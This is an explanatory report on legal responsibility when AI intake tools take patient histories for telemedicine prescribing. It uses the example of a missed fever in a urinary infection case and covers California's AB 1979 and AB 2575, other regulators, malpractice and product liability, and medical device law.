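### Language, disability and answers from someone else

There is least evidence about the patients who may have the most trouble using a chat window. The Boston study enrolled only patients who could use a computer and whose records listed English as their primary language. Even so, about 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of problems with their devices. Supervisors also noticed that older patients often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines.

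PreA reached a broader group. It accepted speech as well as typing, and its designers simplified the language for people who read poorly. About 22% of the participants were relatives or other carers. Consultations became shorter for both carers and patients, and at every level of education, but Tao and colleagues don't report whether the histories were equally accurate across these groups. They also excluded people who couldn't communicate by mobile phone, so the trial provides little evidence about patients whose disabilities prevent that.

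Carers can add facts that the patient hasn't noticed, such as a change in the way he walks, but they can also be wrong about how he feels. Sorin and Klang therefore want the summary to identify who reported each symptom. For patients who need an interpreter, they cite research in children's emergency care, where a smaller share of errors were potentially harmful when the interpreter was a professional than when the interpreter was untrained. It is still unknown whether AI translation during intake performs more like a professional interpreter or an untrained one.

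### What patient confirmation can fix

AMIE and g-AMIE both summarise the conversation for the patient and invite corrections. This works best when the patient can see the mistake and knows the right answer. In another of Sorin and Klang's examples, a patient has been tired for months and has slept badly since changing shifts three weeks ago. The summary wrongly dates the tiredness from the shift change, and the patient corrects it. Asking the patient to add anything missing can also bring out a new fact, as it did with the coffee-ground vomit.

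But a patient can't add a missing fact if she doesn't know it's important. If nobody has asked about fever and she thinks she has a cold, a summary that doesn't mention fever will look complete to her. She may also approve a medical term that she doesn't understand, or press "confirm" because she wants to see the doctor.

The patient may also confirm a different text from the one the clinician reads. In the Boston study, AMIE summarised its understanding for the patient during the chat but wrote the physician's summary after the chat had ended, so a patient who approved the first text could not have caught an error that appeared only in the second. The same problem arises if she checks a summary in her own language and the clinician receives a translation. The safest arrangement is for the patient to check the text the clinician will read, with her corrections marked.

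### How researchers could measure the errors

Sorin and Klang propose a test that would help separate these failures. Before the intake, researchers would ask each patient a neutral question, such as "What would you like to discuss today?", and keep the answer from the AI. They would then compare it with the conversation, the summary and the later clinical assessment. The failure occurred in the interview if a concern never came up in the conversation, and in the summary if the concern came up but was left out.

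The study would mainly measure the share of patients whose summary leaves out or misdescribes a main symptom or concern. Two clinicians with triage experience would independently judge how urgent each case was, and the study would report missed urgent concerns separately. It would also include patients who gave up partway through, since the software may have served them worst.

This proposal could miss symptoms that neither the patient nor the AI mentions. The woman with burning urination would probably tell the researchers about the burning but not the fever. If the AI didn't ask about fever either, it would be missing from her list, the conversation and the summary, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the omission. The later assessment might still reveal it in a live visit, but a study of asynchronous services would need a clinician to interview at least a sample of the patients again.

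## Who is responsible in law for the diagnosis and the prescription?

Under licensing law, the clinician who signs a prescription is responsible for it, whether a person or software took the patient's history. This applies even if, for example, a woman with burning urination gets the wrong antibiotic because the AI summary left out her fever. A telemedicine service cannot transfer the clinician's duty to software by calling the software "intake". Whether the woman could also get compensation, and from whom, is a separate question.

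California is a useful example because its medical regulator has written about AI directly and the state enacted a law on AI and clinical judgment in September 2026. Other regulators differ from California most on whether a clinician may prescribe without ever speaking to the patient.

### Who may practise medicine

The Medical Board of California, which licenses and disciplines most of the state's physicians, restates in its *Legislative Analysis* (August 2026) the rule that only a licensed "natural person", meaning a human being, may practise medicine. Physicians may use AI as a tool, but AI may not diagnose or treat a patient or present itself as a physician. Anyone who diagnoses or prescribes without a licence commits a crime under California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* (Public.Law), punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment or both.

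In California, the company behind the app can't hold the authority to diagnose or prescribe. Under *Business and Professions Code section 2400*, corporations have "no professional rights, privileges, or powers". Telemedicine companies in the state therefore usually contract with a medical practice that doctors own, and those doctors make the clinical decisions. The Medical Board of California's guidance on this rule also reserves for doctors some decisions that look like management, such as how many patients a doctor must see in a given period. This matters for asynchronous review because a doctor whose quota allows one minute per case is unlikely to open the transcript.

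The licence must also be valid where the patient is. According to the Medical Board of California (2020), a doctor from another state may advise a Californian colleague but may not give orders or have ultimate authority over the patient's care or primary diagnosis. Fabric Health assigns each case to a clinician from the patient's state because of rules like this.

The law is clear about who must sign but much less clear about how much that person must do. If software ranks bladder infection first and drafts the prescription, and a licensed doctor approves it in five seconds, the doctor has formally made the decision even though the software did nearly all the diagnostic work. California sets no minimum reading time, relying instead on the standard of care and a rule about examining the patient before prescribing.

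### What California requires before a prescription

The standard of care is the skill and care that a reasonably careful clinician would use in the same circumstances. The Medical Board applies it to physicians whether or not they use AI, and whether the tool only takes a history or also suggests diagnoses. Because the standard is based on careful physicians, a physician who never opens transcripts can't defend that habit just by showing that many colleagues do the same. But expectations may shift as the tools spread, since the standard refers to practice at the time of the visit.

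The rule on prescribing is more specific. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2242* makes it unprofessional conduct to prescribe a "dangerous drug", the code's term for prescription medicines generally, without "an appropriate prior examination and a medical indication". A medical indication is a sound medical reason to give the patient that drug. The two requirements are separate. For example, a doctor who examines a patient thoroughly and finds a cold still has no indication for an antibiotic.

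Section 2242 lets a clinician carry out the examination through telehealth, including "a self-screening tool or a questionnaire", as long as the clinician meets the standard of care. The examination therefore doesn't have to be physical or live. Legislators added the quoted words in 2019 through AB 1264. According to the health-care law firm Hooper Lundy, physicians had until then received little guidance on what counted as an appropriate examination in telehealth, and Planned Parenthood sponsored the bill mainly with birth control apps in mind.

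Birth control is unusually well suited to a questionnaire because the patient knows what she wants, and a few questions about smoking, migraine, blood clots and blood pressure identify most of the people who shouldn't take the common pills. Diagnosing an illness this way is harder. The 2019 wording also predates interviews by language models, but it covers telehealth methods "including, but not limited to" questionnaires, so it may cover these interviews too.

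In California, an AI-taken history can count towards the prior examination, and for some complaints it may be all the examination a patient needs. It has to contain the facts a careful doctor would want for that complaint, and the doctor has to use it. Section 2242 makes the questionnaire acceptable only if "the licensee" meets the standard of care. It doesn't explicitly require the doctor to read the answers, but it's hard to see how a doctor could meet that standard if nobody looked at them.

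Whether the doctor can rely on the AI summary alone depends on the patient's complaint. A summary that reproduces every screening answer could be enough for a routine birth control request. A short summary written by a language model is weaker support when an illness has several possible causes, because such summaries can omit or change facts.

The exceptions in section 2242 are narrow. For example, a doctor covering for an absent colleague may prescribe enough to maintain the patient until the colleague returns, for up to 72 hours. The other exceptions also cover what a licensed clinician may do in particular circumstances, and none lets software replace the clinician.

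The rule also makes it easier for a regulator to act on a single bad prescription. In California, one careless mistake is not usually enough for discipline for negligence, because the code refers to gross negligence or repeated negligent acts. Prescribing without an appropriate examination is a separate ground for discipline and doesn't require repeated acts.

### The urinary infection case under these rules

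The table applies section 2242 to five versions of the woman's asynchronous visit. In each, the clinician has an AI summary and can open the transcript. The right-hand column gives an interpretation of that section, not the outcomes of decided cases.

| What the intake contains | What the clinician does | Is the prior examination likely to be adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| Burning only; she answered "no" to fever, back pain and pregnancy | Reads the answers and prescribes for a bladder infection | Probably yes |
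| Burning and back pain in the summary; fever only in the transcript | Reads the summary and prescribes for a bladder infection | Probably no |
| Burning and back pain; nobody asked about fever | Prescribes without asking | Probably no |
| Burning and back pain; nobody asked about fever | Writes to her, learns of the fever and arranges an urgent assessment | Yes, and the answer changes the treatment |
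| Burning only; she has a fever but answered "no" | Reads the answers and prescribes for a bladder infection | Probably yes, though the treatment is wrong |

The second row is the original case. The clinician could say with some truth that the software hid the fever. But the summary included back pain, which by itself is a reason to ask about fever in a patient with urinary symptoms. A careful doctor would have opened the transcript or messaged the patient, and either step would have revealed the fever.

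If the summary had also left out the back pain, or had changed her report of a fever to "no fever", the clinician would have had a coherent account of a simple bladder infection with no warning sign. It is much less clear whether a careful doctor would still have opened the transcript. That might depend on what the doctor knew about the tool's error rate and whether the service told doctors to check. Under Maple's instructions, for instance, clinicians are responsible for checking the summary with the patient, so a Maple clinician who skipped that step would have trouble arguing that nobody expected it.

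The last row shows the limit of the duty. The standard of care doesn't require a correct diagnosis, and a doctor who asks the right question and gets a false answer may have done nothing wrong.

A suggested diagnosis wouldn't change these results. If the software had put "bladder infection" at the top of a differential, the clinician would still have had to examine the patient properly and have a reason to prescribe the drug. The suggestion could count against the clinician if kidney infection came second on the list and the clinician did nothing to exclude it.

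### Regulators that want more than a questionnaire

Maryland's telehealth rules, published by the Maryland Division of State Documents, bar podiatrists from treating or prescribing "based solely on an online questionnaire". The rule for optometrists, *Patient Evaluation*, bars prescribing based solely on a "static" online questionnaire. An optometrist could argue that this ban doesn't cover an AI interview that adapts to each answer, because such an interview isn't static.

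That argument wouldn't settle the matter, because the optometry rule separately requires a clinical evaluation appropriate to the patient and the condition, though the evaluation may be asynchronous. The podiatry rule's wording doesn't leave room for that argument, although a regulator would still have to decide whether a conversation with a chatbot is a "questionnaire". Neither rule governs physicians, but physicians' regulators also have to choose whether to judge the format of the questions or the quality of the evaluation.

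The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the state boards that license American doctors and writes model policies that those boards can adopt. Its 2014 telemedicine policy treated a prescription based solely on an online questionnaire as below the standard of care. In 2024 its delegates adopted a report on AI in clinical practice, which holds physicians who choose to use AI responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. California's Medical Board refers to that report in its own analysis, but the state's statute is more permissive about questionnaires than the federation's 2014 policy.

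Under the General Medical Council's prescribing guidance, UK doctors who prescribe remotely should make an adequate assessment and establish a dialogue with the patient. This allows written consultations, but the duty falls on the doctor, so a long exchange between the patient and an AI probably doesn't count as that dialogue. A doctor who read the transcript and then messaged the patient about the symptoms would be more likely to meet the duty.

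Australia's regulator is the strictest of the group. The Medical Board of Australia's telehealth guidelines, in force since September 2023, do not support prescribing for a patient who has had no real-time consultation in person, by video or by phone. This includes requests by text, email, live chat or online form when the practitioner has never spoken with the patient. A doctor who prescribes this way must be able to explain why it was appropriate and necessary. Even the case in the first row of the table is a problem under these guidelines, because the doctor and patient never spoke, although the AI asked every relevant question and the doctor read every answer.

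The virtual care standard of the College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia (CPSBC) requires a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist to make sure that any physical examination normally expected beforehand takes place. The doctor may not put it off because the visit is virtual. Although the provision concerns referrals, the same reasoning applies to prescribing antibiotics for the woman with fever and back pain. Doctors who suspect a kidney infection often press or tap on the patient's back to check for tenderness, which an intake tool cannot do.

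The case for California's approach is that a live conversation doesn't guarantee quality. A rushed phone call may collect less information than a thorough written interview, and banning questionnaires would make simple, low-risk treatment harder to get. The case for Australia's approach is that a live conversation lets patients mention things nobody asked about, and that regulators can verify that a call took place much more easily than that a doctor read a page of text. Australia's case has some force for AI intake in particular, because a summary doesn't show which facts are missing.

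A live consultation can still miss important information, though. *The Rise of Telehealth 'Pill Mills'* (Semuels, 2026) describes an elderly man whose blood pressure kept dropping. His primary care provider, Chad Wittekind, adjusted his medicines without success. He found the cause, an erectile-dysfunction drug from a telehealth website, only after many questions and several appointments. The man hadn't reported taking anything new, and Wittekind didn't know about the drug because another prescriber had treated him separately.

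### California's AB 1979

AB 1979 became law on 30 September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, a law firm's summary. Assembly member Mia Bonta wrote the bill and the California Nurses Association sponsored it. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), places two main duties on hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices:

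- They must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care.
- They may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

The first duty is weaker than it looks, and earlier drafts of the bill, available in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), went much further. One would have barred clinics from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment. The next would have barred them only from using AI to replace that judgment. By April, the bill required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, according to the Medical Board of California's May *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It also required that a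 licensed professional "exercises" independent judgment when reviewing and approving a decision based on that output. Each violation would have carried a civil penalty of up to $2,500.

Hospitals, insurers and technology companies opposed that version. In *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, Farouk (2026) urged legislators on behalf of the California Hospital Association to amend the bill or vote against it, arguing that AI tools assist clinicians and reduce their non-clinical workload. Legislators then dropped the "solely" rule and replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise". The Medical Board was neutral by August.

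The change of verb affects what the clinic must do in the woman's case. Under the April draft, a clinic would have had to ensure that the doctor actually used independent judgment before approving the antibiotic. Under the final law, it has to take reasonable steps to ensure that the doctor could use it. A clinic whose doctors are free to open the transcript, change the diagnosis and refuse the prescription may comply even if they rarely do any of this. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) similarly describes the law as ensuring that doctors "can use their own professional judgment".

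The law still gives some support to a doctor under pressure. A service that hid the transcript, locked the suggested diagnosis or allowed only a few seconds per case would have difficulty showing that its doctors could still judge for themselves. But a doctor who disagrees with the software has no specific protection from retaliation by an employer. According to CalMatters (2026), AB 2575 included that protection, but the governor vetoed the bill.

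The second duty is firmer. It would prevent a clinic from letting software diagnose the woman's infection and send the antibiotic to a pharmacy by itself, or letting an unlicensed call-centre worker carry out a diagnostic assessment under the AI's direction. The five-second approval is again the difficult case. The law does not define "independently", so a regulator would have to decide whether software acts independently when a doctor signs everything it produces. The regulator may well decide that it does not, as long as the doctor is able to refuse.

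#### Does AB 1979 cover a tool that only takes a history?

AB 1979 defines a clinical decision support system as AI that produces "a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis" that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. This definition clearly covers a tool that suggests a differential diagnosis.

A tool that only collects the history is harder to classify. The definition excludes systems that provide "patient education and pre-visit materials and preparation", to the extent that the system can do this by itself without a licence. A company could argue that taking a history before the visit is preparation, and unlicensed medical assistants often note a patient's symptoms before the doctor comes in. But the phrase appears in a list with appointment reminders and payment processing, which suggests legislators were thinking of clerical tasks,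 such as telling a patient to fast before a blood test.

The law also exempts some automated documentation, provided it "does not involve the application of professional judgment". Copying the patient's answers into a record seems to qualify. Deciding which symptoms to leave out of a summary looks more like judgment, as does deciding that her case can wait until morning. There is therefore a stronger case for exempting a tool that stores each answer in a fixed field than a language model that writes a selective summary.

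A vetoed bill, SB 903, would have made a related distinction explicit for mental health. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) explains that the bill would have let an AI score a questionnaire but required a professional's judgment to interpret the result. AB 1979 gives no such example for intake. Until a licensing board or a court interprets AB 1979, a cautious service would assume that the law applies to its AI summaries.

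A doctor who relies on a history-only tool must still meet the standard of care and the prior examination rule, even if AB 1979 doesn't cover the tool.

AB 1979 also classes a business that offers a health care chatbot to consumers as a "provider of health care", but only under California's medical confidentiality law. This classification gives the business duties about patients' information but doesn't license the business or its chatbot to treat anyone.

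### Done: a prosecution over remote prescribing

Regulators and prosecutors acted against careless remote prescribing before AI intake became common. The best-known recent case involves Done, a San Francisco company that sold online treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Newsome writes in *ADHD Undone* that its founder wanted to make treatment "as easy as ordering takeout".

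A federal jury convicted Ruthia He, the founder and chief executive of Done Global, and David Brody, its clinical president. Their crimes included conspiracy to distribute controlled substances illegally, health care fraud, and deceiving pharmacies and insurers to get medically unnecessary stimulant prescriptions filled (Maxwell, 2026, *SF Telehealth CEO Gets Six Years In Prison*). In July 2026 a judge sentenced He to six years in prison and fined He and Brody $1 million each. The scheme distributed 37 million Adderall pills, according to Pennic (2026), in *Done Global Executives Sentenced to Prison in $90M Online Adderall Fraud Case*. The fraud was worth $90 million according to that headline and $100 million according to Law360's, *2 Ex-Telehealth Execs Sentenced For $100M Adderall Scheme*.

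Licensed clinicians signed Done's prescriptions. When the US Justice Department announced the arrests in June 2024, it alleged that the company limited the information available to these prescribers, told them to prescribe stimulants even to patients who did not qualify, and kept first appointments under 30 minutes. It also alleged that Done structured their pay to discourage follow-up and let patients set up automatic monthly refill requests.

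Prosecutors did not present it as a case about AI. The automation they described was a simple recurring message, and the pressure on clinicians came from managers and pay. An AI intake tool could make a similar operation cheaper to run by producing a tidy history for every patient and leaving the clinician little to do except approve. The tool would not provide a defence, because under federal law a prescription for a controlled substance is valid only if a practitioner issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice, and a well-written summary does not make the purpose legitimate.

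Done is an extreme example, however. Stimulants are controlled substances, which carry much heavier penalties than antibiotics, and the jury found that the executives had conspired to break the law. A hurried doctor who misses a fever in an honest service would probably face a licensing board or a malpractice claim, not a criminal court. The case does show that the people who design a service can be held responsible, even when somebody else signs the prescription.

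### Why Utah's pilots needed a waiver

A service in which AI takes the history and a clinician prescribes can operate under ordinary licensing law. Utah's pilots cannot operate under it, because at some stage the software renews or issues prescriptions without a clinician's prior approval.

The state made this possible through its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which created an office that can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. Under the agreement, the state relaxes particular rules or penalties for a limited time, and the company accepts conditions such as limits on the service, safeguards and reporting. This lets officials observe a new use of AI before deciding whether to change the law for everyone.

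Such an agreement covers only the company that signs it and the activities it lists. A company with permission to renew existing prescriptions in Utah, for example, couldn't use that permission to diagnose the woman's infection or to treat her in California.

A state cannot waive federal law, and the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug. Because states do the licensing, a supporter of the pilots can argue that Utah's permission is enough. A critic can reply that a temporary agreement with a company is not a licence and that software is not a practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would have allowed AI to qualify as a prescribing practitioner if a state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared the technology. Its sponsor evidently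 thought existing law was unclear on whether AI could prescribe.

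## Who answers when wrong intake information harms a patient?

Suppose the woman with burning urination takes the bladder antibiotic for three days, then goes into hospital because her kidney infection has spread to her blood. She recovers but loses a month's wages. She could sue the clinician who signed the prescription, the telemedicine service and the company that developed the AI intake tool, but she would have to prove something different against each.

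As of early December 2026, no court appears to have published a ruling on AI intake. Most malpractice claims settle or end before trial, so patients may have been harmed without a published ruling. Judges would have to apply ordinary negligence and product liability law, which in the United States varies by state.

### The clinician

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her harm. The duty is clear here because the clinician accepted the case and prescribed, so the dispute would be over the standard of care and causation.

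She would normally need another clinician to testify about the standard of care. That expert, like a licensing board, could point to the back pain and the unopened transcript. The defence could call an expert to say that back pain is common and that careful clinicians reasonably rely on summaries for routine complaints.

To prove causation, she must show that proper care would probably have prevented the harm. A clinician who knew about the fever would probably have arranged an urgent assessment and chosen an antibiotic that works in the kidney. But she already had the infection when she opened the app, so she can claim only for the extra illness that the wrong treatment caused. If the bacteria were resistant to the usual kidney antibiotics too, the clinician could argue that she would have ended up in hospital anyway.

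A diagnosis suggested by the software could help either the patient or the clinician in a lawsuit. In a 2025 *NEJM AI* study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in invented cases about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants sided with the patient more often when an AI had flagged the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. Jurors might similarly be more likely to side against a clinician who ignored the software's suggestion of a kidney infection. The comparison is loose because the experiment was about scans and its participants didn't deliberate as a real jury would.

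### The telemedicine service

An employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, so if the service employs the clinician, the woman doesn't have to prove that the service itself did anything wrong. But many telemedicine clinicians are contractors, and in California the employer may be a separate doctor-owned practice. She could then argue that the app led her to believe the clinician worked for the service. The app's logo, booking page and receipts would support her argument, but clear terms of service to the contrary would weaken it.

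She could also claim that the service organised the work negligently. It might have allowed clinicians only a minute per case, put the transcript several clicks away or ignored clinicians who complained about missing symptoms. Fifty earlier complaints about missing symptoms would be much stronger evidence against the service than one summary that left out a fever. Her lawyers would ask for any such complaints, and for the log of who opened the transcript and for how long.

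A service that tells clinicians to check the AI's work, as Maple does, could cite that instruction in its defence. This is a reasonable defence if clinicians had time to follow the instruction.

Providers remain liable in most US states when they use an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*). He described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, which can act with less supervision than an intake tool.

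### The developer

Product liability can make a company pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. The woman would first have to show that the software is a product. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* treats the software that runs AI as a product, but American courts have disagreed about whether software qualifies, because the law developed around physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, where they concerned the app's design and not the ideas expressed in its conversations. An intake summary involves both, because the error is in the wording but may come from the software's design.

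She would then need to identify the defect. If she claims the design was defective, many states require her to show that a safer alternative was practical to build. She could point to a fixed field that prints "not asked" when the software has no answer about fever. g-AMIE's mandatory fields show that such designs exist. The developer could reply that no summariser is perfect and that one omission in thousands of cases doesn't make the design defective. The error rate would then matter a great deal, and the developer probably has the best data on it.

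The patient would find it harder to win a claim against the developer for inadequate warnings if the developer had told clinicians that summaries can omit symptoms. Makers of drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by informing the clinician instead of the patient, and a software developer would argue for the same rule. The warning would also strengthen the patient's case against a clinician who had read it and still didn't open the transcript.

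The patient could also sue the developer for ordinary negligence. California bars anyone who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026).

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It expressly covers software and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Judges may presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. It remains unclear whether the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software sold without a physical product.

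A patient who wins a lawsuit gains little if the defendant can't pay, so the defendant's insurance matters. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, an insurance data company, to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Malpractice insurance is separate, and Doctronic has obtained it while testing AI prescription renewals in Utah. Anderson told Tanner that this might be a sign that technology companies are accepting some shared liability.

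### A fever in the transcript and a fever nobody asked about

The evidence would look different if the AI had never asked about fever.

| Defendant | The transcript has the fever and the summary doesn't | The AI never asked about fever |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The fact was available, and the back pain gave a reason to look for it | Opening the transcript would have shown only a gap, so she must prove that a careful clinician would have asked |
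| Service | Did it give clinicians the time and access to read transcripts? | Did it check that the tool asked standard red-flag questions? |
| Developer | Comparing the two texts shows the error | An expert must explain why a safe design would have asked |

The transcript also helps her with causation, because it proves that she reported the fever that day. If nobody asked about fever, she has to persuade the jury that she would have said yes, and the jury may discount her memory after a hospital stay. If the AI asked and she typed "no", the clinician and the companies would argue that she was at least partly at fault.

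If the summary had recorded the patient's fever as "no fever", the clinician would have a better defence and the developer would have to explain the false statement.

### A heart-screening case in Alabama

*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a 2023 ruling by Alabama's Supreme Court (reproduced by Justia), is useful here, although it concerns software that processed test results rather than a patient's answers. Josh Sampson, aged 29, sought a heart check after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme licensed from HeartWise. Clinic staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result "normal" or "abnormal".

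The report put Sampson's heart ultrasound in the normal range. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he could go on and live his life. He died 17 days later from an inherited heart condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film itself before he died. This resembles a clinician reading an AI summary without reading the transcript.

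HeartWise called its product a screening programme, not a diagnostic one, and said that doctors used their own judgment. It defeated the negligence claim. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes that result to the licensing agreement, which left final medical decisions to doctors. But the court revived the widow's fraud claim against HeartWise. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, a jury could find that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The court also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its two doctors, because those defendants had never asked the trial judge to dismiss them.

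The court made these rulings before trial, so it didn't find anyone at fault. The rulings suggest that a contract giving doctors the final decision can help a developer defend against a negligence claim, but may not protect it from claims about its advertising. A company that promises patients a thorough AI assessment but tells clinicians it supplies only an intake form could face similar claims.

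### Does "administrative" keep a tool out of medical device law?

Maple describes its intake tool to patients as an administrative feature. This matters in device law because regulators start with what the maker intends the product to do. They also consider advertising and how the product works, so calling the tool "administrative" doesn't settle whether it counts as a medical device.

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act excludes some kinds of software, including software for administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's examples are mostly tasks such as billing and scheduling appointments, and a symptom interview doesn't fit easily among them. As with AB 1979, an AI summary that selects from a patient's answers is harder to exempt than a form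 that stores them.

Software that suggests diagnoses to a clinician has its own exclusion from device rules. To qualify, it must let the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. A list of possible diagnoses that shows which answers support "kidney infection" is more likely to qualify than a list of diagnoses alone. Under guidance revised in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions may still not qualify, because a clinician may not have time to review the reasoning.

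This exclusion covers recommendations to professionals, not patients, so it does not cover a tool that shows the woman a list of possible conditions. Under its policy on medical apps, however, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against simple symptom checklists that list possible conditions and advise when to see a clinician. It considers these checklists low-risk.

EU law is stricter than US law about software that suggests diagnoses. Software that only stores or transmits information is not a medical device under EU law, but software intended to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for recommendations that a clinician can review, so the same diagnostic software could be a medical device in France but not in California.

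The UK also looks at the maker's intended purpose. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations, simple transcription that a clinician can easily verify is probably not a medical device, but summarising with generative AI probably is. The guidance isn't about intake, but an AI summary of an intake interview does much the same job as a scribe's summary of a consultation. A British service would be unwise to assume that describing its tool as "collects information only" keeps such a summary from counting as a medical device.

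The developer of an intake tool that falls outside device law can still be sued, and no regulator has checked the product before sale. The strictest form of FDA approval can help a manufacturer, because federal law then blocks many state injury claims, but most AI devices reach the market by easier routes that generally don't give this protection. Bettelheim reports that the FDA is considering a new framework for AI-enabled devices. That framework wouldn't cover intake tools that don't meet the definition of a device.

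### Do clinicians take the blame for systems they don't control?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator can end up protecting the system and its makers.

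National Nurses United (2026), a nurses' union, argues that health care employers require staff to use AI that they can't independently evaluate or easily override, and that developers and employers can then shift responsibility for an injury to the human in the loop.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, took a similar position in the autumn of 2026. Its issue brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians can't be expected to stand between AI and patients when so much of its development and use is beyond their control, as Vaidya (2026) explains in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. The brief also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms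 patients*. Such a clause can make a clinic or hospital cover the vendor's losses from a lawsuit.

Bettelheim reports that in November the AMA went further and called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. It also wants organisations to be responsible for harmful errors made by products they require.

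The words "as intended" would matter in the woman's case, because if the instructions told the clinician to check the summary, a clinician who didn't wasn't using the tool as intended. The AMA's example is a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may be unable to verify. With intake, the clinician can often check the information by opening the transcript or writing to the patient. The complaint about misplaced blame is therefore strongest when a service hides the transcript or leaves no time to read it.

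The California Hospital Association takes the opposite view of who is in control, saying that clinicians have "full authority over care decisions and full accountability for treatment". A sound argument for that arrangement is that a patient knows whom to complain about, a licensing board can discipline that person, and a clinician who expects to answer for a mistake has a reason to look for it. If responsibility is divided, each defendant can blame the other two, and the injured patient has to pay experts to establish who was at fault.

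But a patient can sue more than one party even when one person makes the final decision. The clinician can remain responsible for the prescription while the developer is liable for a software defect and the service is liable for imposing an impossible workload. Shielding physicians from all liability would be riskier for the woman, because she might recover nothing if she couldn't prove a software defect. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring how AI performs.

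### California's AB 2575

California's legislature tried to settle part of this dispute in 2026 with AB 2575. Assembly member Liz Ortega wrote the bill, and the California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored it. Only two of its three main parts were in the final text.

The missing part was a notice to clinicians. The Medical Board of California explained that the April version would have required clinics and hospitals to give staff a written description of any AI system that informed patient care. The description would have covered the system's inputs, known risks, testing and performance, and included a statement that staff could override its output when the standard of care required it. New staff would have received the description when they started, and all staff at least 90 days before a new system went into use.

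In June, legislators reduced this to a list of systems and information on request, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) shows. They had removed it altogether by the time the bill passed on 31 August. This was a loss for intake, because a clinician who knows that summaries often leave out symptoms has a reason to open the transcript.

The second part would have barred employers from retaliating against workers who used professional judgment if the retaliation was "based solely on" their decision to override the AI or rely on it. Workers would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's procedures, except any that required staff to defer to the AI.

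The third part concerned lawsuits. A defendant can sometimes argue that a later act by someone else was a "superseding cause", meaning it broke the causal chain between the defendant's fault and the injury. AB 2575 would have stopped those who developed, modified, selected or deployed a clinical AI system from making this argument about a health worker's failure to override the system. They could still have argued that the health worker was partly to blame.

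If a jury put 30% of the fault on the developer, the developer would owe the woman 30% of her compensation for pain. Under California's general rules, it could also have to pay all of her medical bills and lost wages. If the clinician's failure were a superseding cause, the developer would owe nothing.

The bill was meant to protect clinicians, but its opponents included hospitals, technology companies and, when the Medical Board analysed the April version, the California Medical Association. In a letter of 18 August, the California Hospital Association (2026) and its allies argued that the bill would give staff "unrestrained authority" to override potentially life-saving software. They feared that hospitals couldn't discipline a worker whose override had harmed a patient, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on providers serving poorer patients. Capitol Weekly reported a broader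 objection that the bill could disrupt money-saving AI systems at a time when federal health spending is being cut.

The final text addressed some of this. It dropped the notice and allowed employers to cite a worker's failure to meet the standard of care as the real reason for discipline. It also allowed defendants to present evidence of reasonable precautions, including clear disclaimers.

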